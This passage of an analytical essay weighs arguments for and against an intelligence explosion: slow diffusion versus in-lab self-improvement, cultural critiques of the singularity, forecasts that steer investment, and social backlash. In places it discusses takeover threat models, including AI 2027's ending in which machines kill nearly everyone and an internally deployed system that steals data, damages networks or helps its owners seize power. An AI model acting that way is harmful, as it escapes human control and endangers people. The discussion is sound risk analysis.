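Earlier data show a similar gap. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), published in *Science*, estimated that AI wrote 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States and raised developers' quarterly output, measured in code contributions, by 3.6 per cent.

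These results fit the theory of slow diffusion well, and they come from a field with no licensing boards and few safety rules. But the elasticity reflects how teams worked just after they acquired the tools. The researchers told MIT Sloan that the human processes had not changed, as was the case in factories that attached a motor to the old shafts. If teams reorganise around AI, or agents learn to review and plan as well as they write, the elasticity could be much higher.

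### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander answered the original essay in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He thinks Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious adopters, but that the most aggressive ones determine the pace of adoption. A hospital needed meetings, a contract, technicians and training sessions before it could use a sepsis predictor. Doctors, including Alexander, use language models without any of these steps by typing in a treatment plan and asking what they have missed. Their hospitals have little control over whether they do so.

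He gives similar figures for other professions. In a 2024 study, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. In a survey of programmers, 62 per cent already used it to help with coding. He attributes this rapid adoption to language models being general and human-like. A lawyer can consult one much as she would consult a paralegal, so the technology fits into existing work. He expects these numbers to keep rising.

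This is his best argument, because language models do differ from electricity in how much they can help people adopt them. Unlike a factory owner working out how to rearrange machines around a motor, users can ask a language model how to use it, have it translate between old computer systems and give it instructions in ordinary English. This removes some of the work that made earlier technologies slow to take effect.

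It is weaker as an argument about consequences. When a doctor asks a chatbot for a second opinion, the doctor still makes the decision, signs the prescription and is liable for mistakes. The hospital's procedures, staffing and costs stay the same. Individuals can get advice without going through an institution, but they can't perform surgery, admit evidence or approve a drug that way. Most of the decades in David's story went into changes that institutions had to make.

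Alexander denies that time spent with a technology measures its importance. The average person spends a few minutes a week on Amazon, yet Amazon transformed retail. When the United States announced new tariffs in April 2025, several journalists noticed that the formula resembled what chatbots suggested, though the government denied using one. If an official did get the formula that way, one short session affected the whole world economy. This is a fair objection to counting hours, but Amazon changed retail through warehouses, lorries and contracts that took many years to build, and a count of customers' minutes doesn't include those years.

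He also mentions a study in which AI made programmers slower, and jokes that if a harmful tool spreads this fast, a useful one will spread even faster. But if people adopt a tool that makes them slower, adoption figures are weak evidence of benefits, which was the guide's complaint.

The two sides disagree about why AI can be slow to learn from experience. Narayanan and Kapoor note that driverless cars needed over two decades of cautious trials, whereas a program can learn chess in hours by playing itself. Alexander replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay must come from AI's inefficient use of data. He argues that this efficiency could improve and sees no reason for it to stop at the human level.

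He is probably right about learning, although a teenager has sixteen years of experience with moving objects before the first lesson. But he doesn't address how to prove that a machine drives safely. Society licenses new drivers after a short test because it knows roughly how people drive. It doesn't know this about a new kind of machine, so even one that learned to drive in an afternoon would still have to cover all those miles before anyone could be sure of it.

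### Laboratories that use their own AI

Alexander's other main reply is that an intelligence explosion doesn't need hospitals or courts to adopt AI. The actors who matter most in *AI 2027* are the AI laboratories, the government and the armed forces. Laboratories face little regulation, know more about AI than anyone else and already use their newest models in their own research. Once they have superintelligence, he writes, they can use it to overcome the remaining bottlenecks, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

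According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, the basic difference between *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology" is how AI advances. In *AI 2027*, a laboratory develops superintelligence in relative isolation. In "AI as Normal Technology", progress comes from a loop between research and real-world use, so later inventions depend on what people learn from earlier products.

For research on AI itself, Alexander's point is largely correct. All four of Narayanan and Kapoor's stages can take place in one building. The same engineers may invent a method, turn it into a tool and use it the next day, and a manager can change how a team works without asking a regulator. The laboratories report that AI now writes a share of their code far higher than any Census figure for AI use. They still face bottlenecks such as code review and the supply of chips, but these are limits on research and don't depend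 on how quickly hospitals adopt AI.

The argument is weaker where a laboratory needs knowledge of the outside world. A laboratory can test code or a proof by itself, but it can't find out whether a treatment works, or how a ministry really makes decisions, without involving patients or officials. Much of that knowledge is unwritten. A laboratory might therefore produce a system that is far better than people at designing AI but only moderately useful in a hospital. Alexander expects a sufficiently intelligent system to learn the rest quickly, perhaps from the hundreds of millions of daily conversations with ChatGPT. Much of the dispute depends on how far general ability can make up for missing experience, which nobody has yet shown.

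Superintelligence also might not eliminate red tape. Air traffic control is out of date because the people in charge lack money, agreement about who bears the risk, and a way to replace the system while aircraft are using it. They already know what the delay costs, so the obstacle is not a lack of good arguments. An AI could help by making the replacement cheaper and the plan better, but many separate people would still have to approve it, and some of them benefit from blocking it.

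Evidence of government and military use is harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to answer. Alexander cites a survey in which 51 per cent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and $800 million in contracts that the US Defense Department signed with four AI companies in 2025. "AI as Normal Technology" explicitly leaves out military AI because so much of it is secret and its dynamics are different. This omission is serious because armed forces can order their members to change how they work, and fear of a rival can override the caution that slows civilian adoption.

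### New firms in place of old ones

Someone could also accept that existing organisations change slowly but expect new ones to replace them. A firm that used AI for nearly all its work from the start would have no old routines to unlearn and few staff to retrain. If it charged much less than its competitors, it would take their customers, and the economy would change even if no old firm adapted. Alexander doesn't make this argument, but it extends his point that the most aggressive adopters set the pace.

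The history of electrification partly supports it. The gains of the 1920s came largely from new factories designed for unit drive, more than from old ones with motors added. Yet such factories had been possible for decades, and the entrepreneurs who built them early didn't displace the old ones. They lacked cheap power and experienced designers, and they needed a great deal of capital.

An AI-run firm in software, translation or advertising would need much less capital. Suppose such firms have 1 per cent of a market and their sales double every year relative to their competitors'. They would have half the market after about six and a half years. If their relative sales doubled every four months, they would reach half in a little over two years. That is far quicker than electrification, though still not sudden.

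Many slow organisations are slow for reasons that would apply equally to a new competitor. A new hospital needs the same licences as an old one, and a new drug company has to run the same trials. A new bank must persuade depositors and regulators that it will survive. Courts and ministries have no competitors, since nobody can open a rival court. A new firm also needs people who will sign contracts and take responsibility, unless the law changes to let an AI do so.

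So the bypass should work best where customers can judge the product themselves and mistakes do little harm. Evidence from app stores suggests a limit even there, because new firms can produce more software at lower cost but still compete for the same people's attention. Much of the effect might be lower prices and failed companies, which would matter a great deal to those companies' workers but would not make the whole economy grow explosively.

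Countries could also bypass one another. If one government allowed AI-run clinics or factories and another didn't, the second might eventually face the competitive pressure that Dafoe describes.

### Whether slow diffusion rules out an explosion

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is compatible with an intelligence explosion. They doubt that self-improvement is close, and they expect automation in AI research to increase gradually, but they say the speed of progress in methods is not directly relevant to AI's impacts. Alexander answers that his model has no sudden jumps either, and that continuous change can still be dangerous, just as skiing down Everest would be even though its slope is continuous.

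Slow diffusion of AI could prevent an intelligence explosion only by depriving AI systems of something they need to keep improving AI. The most likely shortage is of money, because laboratories rely on investors who expect customers to pay later, though progress that came mainly from better software would be less affected. The other possible shortage is of experience of the outside world, which matters more for a system meant to be superhuman at everything than for one that only has to be superhuman at AI research.

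If neither shortage stops the loop, slow diffusion delays the effects that most people would notice, such as cheaper goods, new medicines and lost jobs, but not necessarily the dangers. According to the guide, risks, like benefits, arise from deploying AI, not from developing it. But a laboratory that gives an AI system access to its computers and lets it run experiments has already deployed it, even if no customers know about it. Such a system could steal data, damage other people's networks or help its owners gain power while hospitals were still deciding whether to adopt an earlier model.

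Slow diffusion could make an intelligence explosion harder to see. Voters and officials judge AI mainly by the products they use and by what has happened to jobs and prices. If those lag years behind what exists inside the laboratories, daily life will seem normal for some time after it has stopped being a good guide to what AI can do. The Census series measures firms' use of AI, so it would look much the same in the first months of an explosion as in an ordinary year.

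## The singularity as a cultural story

Anyone preparing for an intelligence explosion that official statistics would miss has to rely on forecasts and the picture of the future behind them. Some critics trace that picture to Christian ideas of salvation, eugenics or the ambitions of large corporations, and often treat these origins as a reason not to believe it.

Rejecting a belief because of its origin is the genetic fallacy, and a belief's resemblance to religion does not show whether it is true. Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed that the universe expanded from a tiny initial state. Some astronomers distrusted his theory because it sounded like Genesis, but later evidence supported it.

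If hope or fear would have led people to a belief whatever the evidence, the number of people who hold it is weak evidence that it is true. A critic who can show this about the singularity gives us a reason to discount its advocates' confidence, but still has to answer Good's and Chalmers's arguments.

The suspicion that a hope of escaping death shapes AI forecasts can be tested, because forecasters with that hope should tend to predict human-level AI just in time to save themselves. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined 95 dated predictions and found no such pattern. But more than a third of the forecasters expected human-level AI 16 to 25 years after they were writing. This clustering is a good reason to distrust the dates, but not to attribute them to a fear of death.

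### Salvation, eugenics and corporate power

In *Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Robert Geraci (2008) compares popular books on robotics and AI with early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. In both, people feel alienated from the present world, long for a heavenly one, and expect purified bodies for it. In the modern books, writers such as Moravec and Kurzweil resent the limits of the body and hope to continue as software in a paradise of intelligent machines. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, finds the same hope among their successors.

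The likeness is close for Kurzweil but much weaker for Good, whose argument about machine design neither requires discontent with the body nor promises a new one. The pattern is also very common. Stephens (2015), in *The Technological Singularity*, thinks the singularity resembles classical Marxism, in which history also ends in utopia. Because the resemblance fits so many doctrines, it is little evidence of where any of them came from.

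Stephens has better evidence that the story of the singularity is older than the data on computer chips. Early in the twentieth century, the American historian Henry Adams proposed a formula for the acceleration of progress based on coal consumption, and Stephens reports that Adams forecast a singularity for 2025.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres (2024) make the more political argument that the values behind the pursuit of AGI descend from Anglo-American eugenics. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of these favour enhancing people, creating new kinds of mind or giving great weight to the distant future. In their view, the AGI movement has kept many of the eugenicists' prejudices, and it uses talk of safety to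 avoid accountability while its systems harm marginalised groups. They want researchers to build systems that have defined tasks and can be tested for safety.

Their evidence includes the movements' histories, their interest in IQ and the people who fund them. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was later president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Globaia, which has published a digest of the paper, cautions that many people who work on AI are unaware of these ideologies and that few of those associated with them hold every view described.

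Gebru and Torres mainly discuss which future people ought to want. History is more relevant to that question than to whether machines can improve themselves, where relying on it would be the genetic fallacy. No experiment can reveal an inherited prejudice about whose intelligence counts, but knowing its history may lead people to look for it.

Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, replies that the label groups people who share assumptions but not beliefs. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it will kill people. Both assume AI will transform the future, much as Republicans and Democrats both assume that citizens should elect their leaders. Brennan also sees nothing sinister in atheists looking for meaning and hope in a better world. In Brennan's view, the real dispute with Torres is factual. Whether someone worries more about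 AI than about climate change depends on whether they think AI might cause human extinction within 30 years.

Brennan is right that the label can't settle the factual question, but this point answers only the charge that the movement is dangerous. Torres's *TESCREAL* also makes a separate historical claim, that the movement started the race to build AGI. That claim could be true even if the movement is harmless and its forecasts are correct.

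Davis (2021), in *Whose Singularity?*, thinks a desire for immortality guides the corporate development of general AI. He argues that the singularity would let executives preserve their wealth and power forever, and that the story helps establish the business corporation as the highest authority over social life. His evidence is mostly public statements and press reports. Google founded a company, Calico, with the stated aim of "solving" death. Peter Thiel, an early investor in Facebook, has put money into cryonics and supports "seasteading", the building of artificial islands outside any government's territory. Google also unveiled barges that Davis says could operate in international waters.

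These projects show that some very rich people want to live longer and listen less to governments, but not that either wish explains why companies build AI, since profit is a sufficient motive. The barges are a poor example because Google described them as showrooms for new products and soon abandoned them. Davis also defines the singularity as a merger of human consciousness with machines, which Kurzweil hopes for but which is not part of Good's loop. Davis's worry about corporate power is more convincing without the theory of immortality, because it depends only on the fact that a few companies build nearly all the leading models.

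In three of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence, people become part of that intelligence or improve their own brains. In the other, computers wake up by themselves. Compact's *Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro* (2026) makes the Marxist argument that this last route became the popular version of the singularity because capitalism accustoms people to seeing their own collective work as an independent thing that controls them. A simpler explanation is that engineers learned to train better models much faster than they learned to improve brains.

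### Newitz on the missing social change

Annalee Newitz, a journalist and novelist, has a different complaint, that singularity stories fail to imagine how society changes. In the Gizmodo article *Why the Singularity isn't going to happen*, Newitz recalls an enthusiast who expected potato chips to taste ecstatically good after the singularity. In that future, people have better versions of what they already want. Newitz argues that important technologies change what people want and cause problems that nobody had imagined. Penicillin cured many deadly diseases, but bacteria then evolved resistance. Early reformers expected industry to free the poor from physical labour, but when Friedrich Engels walked through Manchester in the mid-nineteenth century, he was shocked by how pollution and factory life had ruined people's lives.

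Newitz overstates the medical case by saying that antibiotics left people just as vulnerable to disease in the long run. Someone who catches pneumonia today is far more likely to survive than someone who caught it in 1930. But the examples do show that a very successful technology can still have serious consequences its supporters didn't foresee.

Newitz's criticism of stories that promise abundance is fair, but Vinge, who thought nobody could imagine life after the singularity, would have agreed with much of it. *AI 2027* does not promise paradise either. Even the ending in which the machines kill nearly everybody keeps a familiar scene, in which bioengineered, human-like creatures sit in something like an office all day and approve of whatever the machines report. This is evidently meant as a grim joke. Newitz's objection applies better to the years before the takeover, when AI transforms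 research within months while the government, the company and the working day remain recognisable.

### A singularity in the nineteenth century

In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), Cosma Shalizi wrote that the singularity had already happened, in the industrial revolution and the "long nineteenth century", and was over by the end of 1918. He said that period showed the usual signs: technology grew exponentially, yet even geniuses couldn't predict it; human life changed in profound and disorienting ways; railways and telegraphs overcame old limits of distance; and people became closely bound to machines.

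The age also had inhuman intelligences, namely markets and modern bureaucracies. Shalizi describes them as vast information-processing systems that treat people as expendable, including the people who make them up. He says they have a drive to expand, but he declines to call it a purpose. He isn't sure that "intelligent" is the right word either, because these systems calculate constantly without thinking as people do.

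Henry Farrell, Shalizi's co-author on large models as cultural technologies, developed the idea in *Understanding AI as a social technology* (2025). He drops Shalizi's end date of 1918 and describes a "Slow Singularity" that is still going on, whose successive stages are mechanisation, electricity, computers and AI. In his account, new technologies take effect slowly because each requires large social changes, and people fight over which changes should happen and who should benefit. Engineers had compared language models with shoggoths, servants in an H. P. Lovecraft story that rebel against their masters. Farrell replies that markets and states are such monsters too, and that people have lived among them for centuries and grown used to them. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), he and Shalizi call the whole process the Long Industrial Revolution.

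Industrialisation had a feedback loop. In the 1770s the ironmaster John Wilkinson built a machine that bored cylinders accurately enough for James Watt's steam engine, and one of Watt's first engines then supplied air to Wilkinson's furnaces. Better iron-working led to better engines, which helped produce more iron. The methods of invention improved too. The economic historian Brad DeLong, who takes up Shalizi's claim, divides the period into one stage, from about 1750 to 1870, that opened up possibilities and another, from 1870 to 2010, that set the pattern of modern life. He dates the second stage partly from the appearance of the industrial research laboratory and the modern corporation.

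But this loop was extremely slow by the standards of an intelligence explosion. *Slouching Towards Utopia*, a review of DeLong's book of the same name, reports that the welfare of a typical person in the global North barely doubled in the 120 years after 1750, which is growth of about 0.6 per cent a year. Parliaments, trade unions and churches had generations to respond, whereas the main events in *AI 2027* take less than a year.

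Industrial systems also couldn't redesign the minds they depended on. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* makes this argument about companies. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because many people can work on the parts. But if a company as large as Microsoft had been asked to play Go in 2010, it could have done little better than let its best player play. Companies think no faster than their staff, and they can't improve the basic workings of a human brain. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* says they come closest to what Bostrom calls collective superintelligence, which is different from thinking faster or better. An AI system that can rewrite its own methods and copy itself would not have these limits.

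Industrial systems also continued to need people. Workers could strike, voters could demand factory laws, and officials could refuse orders. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012) makes a similar comparison, calling corporations artificial agents that already share the world with humans. He thinks the risk of a robot takeover is very small and wants rules that make corporations behave responsibly. Such rules work partly because a court can fine or imprison the people in charge. Nobody knows what would replace those penalties for a machine that needed no staff.

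Dependence on people did not always make these systems safe. Farrell and Shalizi describe how provincial statistics in Maoist China systematically exaggerated harvests, so that the central authorities took too much grain and more than 30 million people starved. Most of the officials were presumably not trying to cause a famine. Arbital notes that people inside a company would refuse to carry out a plan that killed everyone, but their willingness to refuse is little protection when none of them can see what the system as a whole is doing.

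Shalizi's comparison therefore fits the upheaval and unpredictability of a singularity much better than its speed or the independence of its machines. It is a useful warning against treating AI as wholly unprecedented, but it gives no reason to think that an explosion won't happen. An advocate could even use it as support, since growth that sped up enormously once could do so again, as Hanson has argued. Farrell acknowledges that the social shocks he wants to study would look like "irrelevant froth" to someone convinced by *AI 2027*.

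### Forecasts that change what they describe

A different argument concerns performativity, the way a description or forecast can help bring about what it describes. This argument avoids the genetic fallacy because it doesn't depend on the forecast being false.

The best-known form of performativity is the self-fulfilling prophecy. The sociologist Robert Merton used the term in 1948 for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. His example was a sound bank that fails because its customers hear that it is failing and withdraw their money. Performativity also includes forecasts that had some basis from the start but came true sooner or more completely because people believed them.

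A forecast has the most influence when institutions share it. A sociotechnical imaginary is a publicly shared picture of a desirable or feared future that is tied to a technology and can guide investment and policy. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the idea in 2009 by comparing attitudes to nuclear power in the United States and South Korea, which had different policies for the same technology. American officials mostly presented nuclear power as a dangerous force for the state to contain, while South Korean officials presented it as a means of national development.

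Belief in a forecast can also lead people to prevent the predicted outcome, as with a flood warning. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both expect extraordinarily powerful machines but draw opposite conclusions about whether to build them. So critics who say that belief in superintelligence promotes its development need to show who acted on the belief and what they did.

### Moore's law as a target

Computer chips are a well-documented case. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that the number of components on the most economical chip had been doubling every year. He forecast that this would continue for at least ten years, taking the number from about 60 to 65,000, roughly a 1,000-fold increase. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling period to two years, which means only a 32-fold increase each decade.

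Moore's forecast became a schedule in the early 1990s, when the American semiconductor industry began to publish roadmaps based on it. An international version followed at the end of the decade, and its last edition appeared in 2016. A chip factory needs optical equipment, chemicals and design software from many separate suppliers. These need to be ready at about the same time, because a supplier who is two years early has no customers and one who is two years late holds up everyone else. Suppliers could see from the roadmap what size of transistor to prepare for and when. It also marked in red the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet, so researchers could see where to concentrate. Chip makers expected their rivals to keep to the schedule and were afraid to fall behind. Moore came to describe his law as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

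Belief alone does not explain the trend, since components were already multiplying before Moore noticed, and his law held for decades before the industry had a roadmap. Some targets also failed for physical reasons. A 2001 roadmap projected that processors would run at more than 10 gigahertz by 2010, but they became too hot at such speeds, and most stayed at around 3. The law most clearly influenced how much companies were willing to spend. As chip research became less productive, firms kept the trend going by adding people and money, and a shared expectation that the next generation of chips would arrive on time made that spending seem safer. The expectation's effect on the pace is unknown, because nobody can rerun the history without it.

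Superintelligence is a much vaguer target than next year's transistor, and it has no agreed schedule that suppliers could use to decide what to build. The scaling formulas for language models are a closer parallel to the transistor schedule, because a laboratory can use them to tell an investor what to expect from more computing power.

### The founding of the laboratories

Documents and leaders' statements show that several AI laboratories were founded partly because their founders expected superintelligence. Shane Legg wrote a doctoral thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence* two years before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. According to published accounts, he and Demis Hassabis approached Thiel through the Singularity Summit, a conference organised by Yudkowsky's institute. Thiel's fund became one of DeepMind's first investors.

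In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. That May he emailed Elon Musk that people almost certainly couldn't stop the development of AI, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". They launched OpenAI with several others in December. The email is better evidence of motive than the launch announcement, because Altman wrote it privately and it became public only through Musk's lawsuit against the company. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start openai". He may have been exaggerating to tease an opponent of the company, but the claim fits the earlier documents.

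Several people who worried about how others would build powerful AI responded by starting their own companies to build it. According to Farrell, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they feared it was becoming too greedy and careless. They later explained that they had expected AI's impact to rival that of the industrial and scientific revolutions and weren't confident that it would go well. Musk, who had also left OpenAI, founded xAI in 2023, and OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024.

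So the historical part of Torres's claim is well supported for these laboratories, but whether AI would have advanced more slowly without them is much less certain. Google's researchers introduced the transformer to improve machine translation, which didn't require a belief in superintelligence. If Barnett and colleagues are right that inventions arrive soon after their prerequisites, another company would have trained a model like GPT-4 within a few years, and the founders' beliefs only made it happen sooner. Whether those beliefs changed the course of AI or only hastened it is conjecture, because we can't observe how AI would have developed without them.

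### Capital and racing

Some investors have paid for the expectation itself. When OpenAI created a profit-making arm in 2019, it limited its first investors to 100 times their money, so an investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. A cap that high matters only if enormous profits are possible. The company also warned investors to treat their money as something like a donation, because nobody knew what role money would have after AGI. Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion in 2024, a few months after its founding, with no product to sell.

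For other investors the motive is less clear. Citing the journalist Karen Hao's reporting, Farrell and Shalizi say that many funders of AI believed in the singularity and built their business strategies around it. But once ChatGPT had attracted millions of customers, an investor could expect to profit from ordinary software. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* objects that companies offer little proof when they present AGI as the next step for language models, but this doesn't show how many investors believed them. The DAIR institute's website mocks the $7 trillion that Altman supposedly wanted for AGI. Gebru founded the institute. The figure comes from a newspaper report based on unnamed sources, so it is poor evidence of what anyone was willing to invest.

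Leaders have also used the expected explosion to justify speed. In 2023 Anthropic told potential investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 might get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. This commercial version of the feedback loop gives investors a reason to invest early. The same expectation led OpenAI to promise restraint in its 2018 charter. OpenAI warned of a race without time for safety precautions, and promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first and to assist it instead.

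In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China gave similar advice, recommending a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. This is good evidence that the idea had reached official advice, but not that it determined what the American government did. The evidence that China was in the same race is weaker, since its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 was mainly about using AI throughout industry and public services. If American officials overestimated China's interest in superintelligence and China then responded to their programme, the officials would have created the race they feared, much as Merton's depositors ruined their bank. That sequence is plausible, but the public record doesn't establish it.

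The forecast can affect institutions even if it does nothing to bring about superintelligence. In 2025 DOGE, a project led by Musk, cut large parts of the US federal workforce. Shortly after the 2024 election, Farrell or Shalizi had asked someone close to the project whether dismissing so many experts would endanger national security. The person replied that AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to abolish most of the jobs anyway. This is one anonymous remark, and Farrell and Shalizi say the cuts had many causes. But if anyone acted on that reasoning, people lost their jobs because of the forecast, whether or not it was correct.

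Belief in an explosion attracts money, staff and chips, which mostly raise k, the overall pace in the growth equation dI/dt = k·I^p. The belief could also affect p, because companies that expect self-improvement to work will try harder to automate research. But how fast good ideas run out and how far thinking can replace experiments don't depend on what investors believe. If p stays below 1, their money can make AI improve faster for a time but can't produce an explosion.

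## How societies respond to advanced AI

The expectation of an intelligence explosion can also turn people against AI. Jedlička thinks such reactions could change the course of AI before any machine can improve itself, and that forecasters mostly leave them out. His August 2026 paper criticises two accounts of people gradually losing control of society, which he thinks describe a slide towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition.

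However, both accounts discuss governments, markets and public life at length. They reach alarming conclusions because they predict that AI will weaken the institutions that could restrain it. The disagreement is about whether people will respond early and strongly enough, and the events of 2026 provide some evidence.

### The social singularity

Jedlička bases his argument on social mechanisms, which are causal processes that recur when people adopt a new technology. In one of these, interpretation, people act on what they believe a technology means for them. For example, after the Manhattan Project produced the atomic bomb, politicians and the public came to see scientists as a source of military power, and governments and firms spent heavily on fields with military potential.

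Interpretations have more influence once people organise around them. Marx predicted conflict between workers and capitalists. Socialist movements used his theory to justify their cause, their opponents organised against it, and both sides changed the society he had described. Jedlička imagines a similar division over AI, between "AI-loyalists" whose livelihoods depend on the industry and "anti-AI radicals" who have lost work or independence to it.

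Earlier decisions limit what either side can achieve. Jedlička illustrates lock-in with the Gauge Act of 1846, in which the British Parliament settled the dispute over railway gauge. The Great Western Railway's late conversion shows that a political decision can set a direction decades before everyone follows it.

Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, China and the European Union, and thinks the EU's worker protections may let it absorb job losses with less conflict. American research spending and tax relief in the 1990s helped create the internet fortunes that later funded AI laboratories, and he doubts that other countries can easily reproduce those conditions.

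His remaining mechanisms are psychological, and he bases them on theory and experiments more than on history. In a 2026 study by Nozawa and colleagues, children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, and the robots comforted the children while they were away from their mothers. People who grow attached to machines may defend them. Others may feel that a machine is supervising them and try to win back their freedom, a response psychologists call reactance.

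Jedlička thinks these mechanisms could produce a "social singularity", a break in social life that people cause because they expect a technological singularity, whether or not one is coming. The response has to be powerful enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so protest or slow regulation alone does not qualify. A forecast of superintelligence could then prove false because it alarmed governments into stopping the research.

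Chalmers treated social responses to AI as interruptions, and Jedlička is right to study them as part of the process. But his concept of a social singularity is hard to test. He says one might end AI progress, fail to prevent the technological singularity, or provoke a crackdown that strengthens the existing order, and he doesn't specify how strong a response must be to count as one. Read literally, his definition may already fit the founding of OpenAI and its rivals, which probably sped up AI progress.

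### What the Luddites show

In 1811 and 1812, English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines they blamed for their falling wages. Jedlička cites them and the farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s as evidence that disruptive technology provokes organised resistance. He concedes that the direct impact of these revolts was "often short-lived".

The Luddites lost. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, the government sent thousands of soldiers against them, and 17 men were hanged at York in January 1813. The number of power looms in Britain grew from about 2,400 in 1813 to about 100,000 in 1833.

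The Swing rioters did better. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, historians cited by Jedlička, judged theirs the most effective machine-breaking movement of the century, because many farmers did not bring their threshing machines back for years. Farm labour was cheap, so the machines had saved the farmers little money. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck later found that places close to the riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831, a year before the Great Reform Act widened the vote.

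These cases make organised resistance to AI seem likely, and they show that a revolt can influence politics even after the authorities suppress it. But they also suggest that direct resistance works best against machines that give their owners only a small advantage, whereas most governments and firms expect a larger advantage from AI. Both groups also attacked machines that were already taking their work, rather than responding to a forecast, so the cases are precedents for a backlash but not for a social singularity.

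Unlike the Luddites, most workers today can vote and legally join a union. Jedlička points to Hollywood's screenwriters, who went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Their union won a contract that bars studios from requiring writers to use AI and from treating its output as a writer's work. The strike changed how one industry uses AI but did not limit what AI companies could build.

### Institutions that need people

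In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments, markets and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but perhaps more because institutions need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A ruler who treats the population too badly loses revenue, or finds that the police will not obey.

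AI could make economies and governments less dependent on people. In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending and labour receives about 60 per cent of national income. If machines did most of the work, most of that income would no longer go to workers, and firms would have less reason to make what workers want. Governments funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have less to lose by ignoring voters. Kulveit and colleagues compare them to states that rely on oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their citizens because they depend on them less. Automated police would not refuse orders, and a government with good enough surveillance might stop a protest before it began.

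This is also why they don't expect institutions to keep one another in check. Suppose automation takes away most people's wages, and a government taxes AI companies to give everyone an income. Citizens now depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes. If a later government cuts the payments, people have less power to object than they had as workers. Meanwhile, companies can use their profits from AI to lobby for weaker rules, as tobacco firms did with theirs.

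This can happen without any machine plotting against people. Managers and officials hand work to AI because it is cheaper or better, and those who refuse lose out to competitors. Firms and individuals may stop investing in human skills before machines can replace those skills, because they expect them to lose value. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder outcome, in which people stay rich but lose influence, from one in which they can no longer afford land, energy or food.

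Jedlička objects that the account by Kulveit and colleagues contains only feedback that makes matters worse. This is partly unfair, because they discuss strikes, boycotts, elections and revolts, and propose ways to measure and strengthen human influence. They argue that these checks work because institutions need people, so the checks weaken as that need declines. However, they say much less about the intervening years, when a strike could still close a port or a ministry and people might notice what they were losing. Jedlička's mechanisms would have to operate in that period.

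The argument also relies heavily on the idea that institutions behave well because they depend on people. Norway has earned enormous sums from oil since the 1970s and is still a democracy, with a parliament and courts that were strong before the oil came. Laws and habits can evidently survive some loss of dependence, although Norway also continued to tax its citizens heavily. Most rich countries are still far from the situation Kulveit and colleagues fear, since they raise about half of their tax revenue from personal income taxes and social-security contributions.

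### Harms that accumulate

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive catastrophes, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine, from accumulative ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms weaken a society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total is dangerous.

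She uses systems analysis, which traces how a disturbance spreads through connected parts of a society. For example, a trading error can set off automatic responses in financial markets. The economic damage can weaken governments, which can make military conflict more likely. As pressure rises, the whole system may change abruptly, like glass shattering.

She illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. Fabricated images and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use networks of hacked household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Governments watch almost everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the expected new jobs have not appeared in large numbers. None of this requires superintelligence, so her warning would apply even if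 Good's loop never started.

Jedlička says she leaves out conflict, but in one of her feedback loops citizens resist surveillance, governments respond with more of it, and democratic institutions get weaker. Because resistance adds to the damage in that case, a critic who wants to refute her has to show that people's objections will do more good than harm, not just that people will object.

A simple calculation shows why the rate of repair matters. Suppose a society starts with 100 points of resilience, loses 5 points a year to new harms, and could be destroyed by an ordinary shock once it has fewer than 60. If institutions repair 20 per cent of the accumulated damage each year, resilience never falls below 75. If they repair only 10 per cent, it drops below 60 in the sixteenth year. These invented figures illustrate a disagreement between Jedlička, who expects people to repair more as the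 damage becomes visible, and Kulveit and colleagues, who expect AI to make repair harder.

### The employees' letter

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement addressed to the US government. They said that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

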